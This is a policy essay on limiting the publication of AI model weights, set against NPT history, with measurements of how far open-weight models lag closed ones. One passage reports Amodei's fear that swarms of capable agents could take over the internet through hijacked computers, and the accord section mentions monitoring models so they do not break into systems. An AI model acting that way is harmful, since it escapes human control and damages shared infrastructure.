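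Nearly all members have stayed in the NPT, but resentment of its unequal rules has made it harder to add restrictions. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and Brazil still has not adopted the IAEA's stricter Additional Protocol. The NPT could survive that because its central ban never needed to change. A limit on AI weights would need frequent changes as models improved, so the holders would repeatedly have to seek cooperation from countries that remembered how well they had kept their earlier promises.

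### An Article VI for AI

A state can disarm by dismantling warheads, but an AI company that deleted its strongest model would still have the chips, the code and the people who trained it, and could probably train it again for less. Restraint by AI holders would therefore mostly mean leaving stronger models unbuilt, or building them more slowly. The strict form of this restraint is a common cap, as in the MIRI draft agreement. A treaty could instead copy Article VI and only require the holders to negotiate about a cap, but given the nuclear experience, non-holders would be unwise to give up much in return.

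A better clause would contain a number, a date by which the holders had to accept it, and a penalty if they did not. The penalty is the hard part. If the limit on publishing weights lapsed after five years unless a majority of non-holders voted to renew it, non-holders would have the power that the NPT's members gave up in 1995. But if the limit protected people from a model that could help someone make a pathogen, letting it lapse would endanger everyone, and the holders might guess that the non-holders would never let that happen. Automatic payments to non-holders, or a right to better access, would be a more believable penalty because non-holders would gain from imposing it.

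Someone would also have to check that the holders restrain themselves. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases until 2020, but non-nuclear states had no right to join them. For AI, checking would require access to the companies' training facilities and records, and much of the most discussed recent proposal concerns such access.

### Amodei's proposal and the reply from China

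In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called on his own industry to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) are that AI has begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI and that Hugging Face was attacked in July. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

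Amodei's plan has three steps, and he commits his company only to the first. Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

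Two other executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, praised the idea but promised less, and neither endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed with the call for pacing and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything.

Amodei's plan would restrain the holders to reduce the danger but leave their position relative to everyone else much as it is. He writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate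 with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Nuclear powers reason in much the same way when they refuse to disarm before their rivals do. The argument is hard to dismiss in either case, but it can be used indefinitely because there will always be a rival.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay an attempt to contain China. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper as saying that the aim was to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. Amodei's own words give the first accusation some support, since he wants to keep China short of chips and American companies in front. The last is wrong, or at least exaggerated, because his third step is an attempt to bring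 China in.

The newspaper and Amodei both have obvious interests at stake. Anthropic leads the field with OpenAI, and Outlook India notes that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft for a possible stock market listing. A leading company loses less from a general slowdown than one that is trying to catch up. The Soviet Union made a similar objection to the Baruch Plan in 1946, when it was behind in nuclear weapons. The dangers Amodei describes could still be real, and China would be exposed to them as well.

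### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and to make sure the models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Each also agreed to set up an internal team to test these controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work.

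*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so each company could choose a lenient evaluator (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

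These are useful safety practices, and an outside auditor might have caught some of this year's accidents. But none of the four commitments limits how capable a model may become or how quickly companies may improve it, and no Chinese company signed. A company could comply fully and still race, so the accord is closer to the precautions a nuclear state takes with its own warheads than to Article VI.

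Amodei's November essay goes further, outlining American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its successors without people. He says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first steps towards following the rest voluntarily. If passed, the law would be the first of these measures to compel a leading company to slow down.

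### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have been holding talks on AI since the autumn. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported candid and constructive exchanges shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed at that summit to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

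Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline benefited every country by making accidental war less likely, but the two countries' combined arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years.

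Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, as News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. He had already rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". For now the United States looks very unlikely to sign a common cap.

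The most specific result concerns military use of AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the NPT members' conference in May failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons.

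Xi's side gave a compatible but vaguer account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says he called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. It also reports Chinese objections to US Commerce Department rules, issued three days earlier, that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips. Those rules were the only AI measure from that week with clear legal force, and they restrained others rather than the United States itself.

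Presidents Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariffs and the trade truce, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. Neither government has announced that it will propose a limit on its own models.

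### A pause, a pledge and a duty

These steps differ in who can reverse them and in what an outsider can do about a reversal, though news reports often describe them all as the industry or the superpowers "slowing down".

| Form of restraint | Example | Who can end it | Who checks it | What a non-holder can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's pause | OpenAI's halt to training its most capable models in September | The company | Nobody outside, unless the company invites them | Nothing |
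| Voluntary pledge | The White House accord; Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Each company | Evaluators the company has agreed to admit | Complain in public |
| Understanding between leaders | Human involvement in military decisions | Either president | Mostly each side's intelligence services | Complain in public |
| National law | Amodei's proposed legislation, not yet enacted | The country's legislature | Its regulators and courts | Lobby a foreign legislature |
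| Treaty duty | Article VI; no AI example exists | The members together, or one member for itself by withdrawing | Whoever the treaty names | Raise it at a conference, or sue if a court has jurisdiction |

The order has little to do with how much the holder gives up with each step. OpenAI probably gave up far more by pausing, the easiest step to reverse, than by signing the accord. Giving up that much is a good sign of sincerity, but it also means a pause by one company rarely lasts, because its rivals gain while it waits.

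National law would solve that problem inside the United States, and non-holders would benefit from safer models. But Congress could repeal the law after an election, or after a Chinese company took the lead, without having to explain itself to Kenya or Brazil. Only a treaty makes restraint a duty to other countries. Article VI created such a duty, but because it has no deadline or penalty, it has been worth little to the non-nuclear states for more than fifty years. AI's holders have not yet accepted even a duty like that.

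## Would a limit freeze the gap?

As long as the holders accept no duty to slow down, the gap between them and everyone else depends on how fast their models improve and how soon comparable weights become public. Critics of a limit fear that the holders' models would keep improving while public releases of weights stopped. How much that would matter depends partly on how wide the gap is now.

### Somewhere between three and seven months

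Epoch AI combines models' results on many standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the strongest open-weight models have trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months. An earlier edition of the comparison estimated the lag at three months.

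Epoch AI also puts the average gap at eight points, more than the roughly five points that closed models gain in four months. This is probably because closed models improve in jumps. The lag in months is measured from the first closed model that did at least as well, whereas the gap in points is measured to the best closed model now available. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports the same pattern on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, equalled a closed model that was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model was already nine points ahead.

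Hacking is the ability that worries governments most, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only that. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But it warned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

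Later tests give some reason for that caution. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months on hacking in October, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models, open or closed, six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests.

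| Test | Models compared with closed or American ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overall index, since January 2026 | Best open models, on average | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
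| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Open models | About 7 months |
| Dozens of tests (80,000 Hours) | Best Chinese models | 6.5 months |

The index is a fair guide to how well models solve hard problems in tests, but it does not measure how useful a model is in a hospital or a tax office. A point has no fixed value in money, and the score does not reflect a model's price, how well it handles Luganda, or which of its abilities are dangerous. The margins of error are also wide. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the gap itself. Developers can also train their models to do well on famous benchmarks, and if those who publish weights do this more than their rivals, the true lag is longer than it looks.

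### What each rule would do to the gap

Suppose the best closed models keep gaining 15 points a year and the best open ones stay four months, or five points, behind. Without any limit, open models improve as fast as closed ones, and the gap stays at five points.

A rule might let developers publish a model once closed models of the same level had been on the market for twelve months. The gap would then settle at a year's progress, or 15 points, which is about the distance between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. If the rule instead made every developer hold back its own model for twelve months, the gap would be 20 points, because open developers would start the wait four months behind.

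A fixed ceiling does more damage because the gap keeps growing. If the ceiling were set at the level of today's best closed model, open developers would reach it in four months and have to stop. The holders would be 15 points ahead after one year and 30 after two. GPT-4, from March 2023, is 32 points below GPT-5.5, so after two years a country that relied on open weights would be about as far behind as an office still using GPT-4 this spring.

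Under a common cap at today's highest level, open developers would catch up in about four months, provided they could publish models up to the cap. But if governments also banned publishing anything better than today's open models, the gap between holders and non-holders would stay frozen at five points for as long as the agreement lasted.

A cap set below existing models, like the one in the MIRI draft, would also preserve a gap. Epoch AI estimates that even the open model Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much computation as that draft would allow.

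| Rule | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 points | 5 points |
| Publication twelve months after closed models reach the same level | 15 | 15 |
| Publication twelve months after each developer finishes its own model | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed ceiling at today's best closed level | 15 | 30 |
| Fixed ceiling at today's best open level | 20 | 35 |
| Common cap at today's best closed level, with publication allowed | 0 | 0 |
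| The same cap, with no publication above today's best open level | 5 | 5 |

Starting from Epoch AI's eight-point gap would add three points to every row that carries the present gap forward. The pace of progress matters more than the starting gap. The best score rose by only about 12 points between April 2025 (OpenAI's o3) and April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), and at that rate every figure in the table would be a fifth smaller. But if AI sped up its own development and the best score rose by 30 points a year, a twelve-month delay would leave non-holders 30 points behind, and a fixed ceiling would leave them 60 points behind after two years.

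The table also assumes that somebody publishes whatever the rule allows. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, says the leading American companies do not open even their older models, in part because they fear distillation. It proposes protecting companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, on the condition that they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks.

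A treaty could include a similar duty, for example by requiring holders to release each model after a year unless tests found it dangerous. Non-holders should value this much more than permission to publish, which is worthless if the companies with strong models prefer to keep them. The duty would guarantee a supply of models that now depends on those companies' goodwill.

### A supply that comes mostly from China

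Chinese companies have led in open-weight models since 2025, according to *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026). In mid-July, Kimi K3 ranked fourth among all models on the Artificial Analysis index. The strongest Western open model, Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was weaker than the leading Chinese ones. The start-up has disclosed that some of Inkling's training drew on Kimi K2.5.

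Epoch AI's scores give an idea of how good open models would be without China's. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the better American open models at the time, scores 140.8, almost 11 points less than Kimi K2.6. If Chinese companies had published nothing, anyone who wanted open weights this spring might have had to use a model like gpt-oss, nearly 19 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. At 15 points a year, that is a lag of about fifteen months instead of four or five. Inkling has presumably narrowed the difference since, with some Chinese help.

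National projects built on Chinese weights, such as Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 and Singapore's Sea-Lion, would keep the models they already have if companies stopped publishing weights tomorrow. But they would not get the next base model, so they would have to train one, buy access to a hosted model, or keep improving an increasingly outdated one.

A delay would hurt such projects much less than a ban. DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024, and Rakuten launched a model based on it in March 2026, so a rule delaying V3's release by twelve months might not have affected Rakuten at all. National projects take time to choose a base model, collect local text and train on it, so they are usually behind the best open models when they launch.

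Some companies now treat independence from American export rules as a selling point. The Japanese developer Sakana, quoted in Lawfare, advertises its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But a model that relied on Chinese weights would be subject to China's export rules instead.

### Small models and African developers

For many developers, the distance to the frontier is not the main concern. Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers use Chinese models because they are affordable and adaptable, not because they prefer China, and would switch if American companies offered the same. The developer of Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model, started with Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to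 train and need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can learn to handle speech, which helps in places where many people cannot read well.

A delay at the frontier would barely affect developers like Sunflower's, so the charge overstates how much a moderate limit would hurt them. But a fixed ceiling could reach them sooner than its supporters expect, because small models improve quickly too. In Epoch AI's table, the hosted version of a Qwen model with only 35 billion weights scores 144.9 as of February 2026, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model of six months earlier. A model of that size can run on a good laptop. The Qwen model scored about 12 points below the best closed model of the same month, a lag of nine or ten months at 15 points a year. If a treaty fixed a ceiling today at the level of the best closed model, laptop models would therefore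 reach it in less than a year. Phone models would take longer.

A threshold based on size or training compute would spare small models for much longer than one based on test scores, which would suit African developers, and it would be easier to check. But it would protect less well against misuse, because a criminal with a laptop cares about what a model can do, not how many weights it has. Governments drafting a treaty would have to choose between the two, and the Ugandan developer and the people guarding hospital networks could have conflicting interests.

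### Chips, money and staff

Defenders of limits can fairly reply that open weights leave most of the gap in place. The clearest case is computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and China has far more than Kenya. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is 25 times that. Publishing a model doesn't give its users the computing power to train the next one on that scale.

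The biggest models are also hard to run. Even after compression, a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, needs well over a terabyte of memory. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that China is open with its models because Beijing cannot afford the computing power to serve the world from its own data centres. Countries that use the free weights then pay for the machines themselves. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to the way Huawei spread Chinese telecoms equipment. The model is free, but customers come to depend on Chinese companies for the products sold around it.

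Money is scarce outside a few companies too. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which makes giving models away hard to sustain. Skilled people are concentrated in much the same places. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. Even where customers could choose freely, they have mostly used a few providers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88 percent of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Its writer works for a developer of open models and presents the figure as a cause for concern.

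The few companies that decide what to publish can also change their policies quickly. Alibaba kept its largest models closed from late 2025 until July 2026, then reversed that policy within days of a speech in which President Xi praised open-source AI.

These points refute the claim that open weights would make countries equal, which some of their promoters come close to making. They are much weaker against the narrower claim that a limit would make countries more unequal, because a limit on weights would not redistribute any chips.

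### Governments can close the supply without a treaty

The Chinese government has been considering how openly its companies should release AI models. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreigners' access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) concluded in August that China was moving towards a tiered system in which companies would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside the country.

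On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which is another word for weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or some other measure.

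The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which a large or highly ranked model would need a licence only if its developer had trained it on what Chinese regulators call "important data". That condition could determine whether the rule covers most leading models or only a few.

The ministry's reasons would be familiar to any Western supporter of a limit. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's concern that criminals or other non-state groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. The ministry also says that it wants to encourage open-source work, that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that exports for open-source development would get automatic licences once the company had registered them. *How China's proposed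 AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that access over the internet would mostly stay outside the controls. The draft therefore resembles a limit on weights imposed by one country, under which companies could still offer access over the internet but would need permission to export the strongest weights.

The tests in the draft would age differently. No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have used 10^26 FLOP, so the compute threshold restricts nobody yet. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion. If the parameter threshold didn't change, it would soon work as a fixed ceiling on the largest Chinese models, though a company could design a model to stay just under it. The top-ten test is different because newer models push older ones out of the ranking. If a company could then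 publish without a licence, the test would in effect impose a delay. But the draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that China may be shifting from its long embrace of open weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but is not doing so now. Her reading fits the promise of automatic licences better. But the ministry could stop issuing licences automatically, and no foreign government would have a right to object. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but the duty to register exports in advance took effect immediately, which gives the ministry a list of what leaves the country before it decides what to restrict.

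Washington could also reduce the supply by banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In a July statement, Anthropic referred to reports that some American officials were considering such a ban, which its head called unhelpful. Foreigners could still download the files. But American firms such as Amazon and Microsoft host Chinese models for customers, and a ban that covered hosting could cut off foreign customers who lack the hardware to run the models themselves.

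### The gap without a treaty

The available evidence doesn't suggest that the gap would close by itself. Open models have trailed by several months through two years of rapid improvement, and measurements differ on whether the lag is shrinking. Chinese developers have kept it short partly through methods that Washington is trying to stop. A CNAS researcher's article for Just Security (2026) lists smuggled chips, rented data centres outside China and distillation of American models. If Washington stopped these methods, the lag would grow even without a limit on publishing weights. Western open developers would probably fall behind too, because they learn from the Chinese models.

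A shortage of chips slows China's developers, but it is also one of their reasons for publishing model weights. Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its lack of computing power. With plenty of chips, Chinese companies could sell access to models they host around the world, as American companies do, and would have less to gain from giving models away. Looser American controls on chips might therefore bring Chinese models closer to the frontier and, some years later, make fewer of them free. That is speculative, but Alibaba's months of keeping its best models closed show that Chinese companies see a commercial advantage in doing so.

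The ranking of AI developers has changed more than the gap between the leaders and the rest. At the start of 2025 few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, and eighteen months later Moonshot had a model in the world's top four. Neither company needed approval from abroad to rise. A ban on publishing weights would deprive newcomers of the kind of help that Inkling's developers got from Kimi K2.5, but licences reserved for the present leaders would end such rises altogether. Araújo Castro objected to freezing the ranking, so by his standard such licences threaten non-holders more than a one-year delay does, even where the delay produces a wider gap in points.

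A government without a leading developer can't count on keeping today's lag of four to seven months if it refuses a treaty. That lag depends on a handful of Chinese companies publishing their best work and on Beijing letting them. If they stopped, the spring figures suggest a gap of perhaps 15 to 20 points, about what a rule with a twelve-month delay would produce. Such a government might reasonably accept the delay if the treaty also obliged the holders to publish when the year was up. It would have no such reason to accept a fixed ceiling, which would leave it further behind every year and give both Chinese and American companies a legal excuse to stop publishing.
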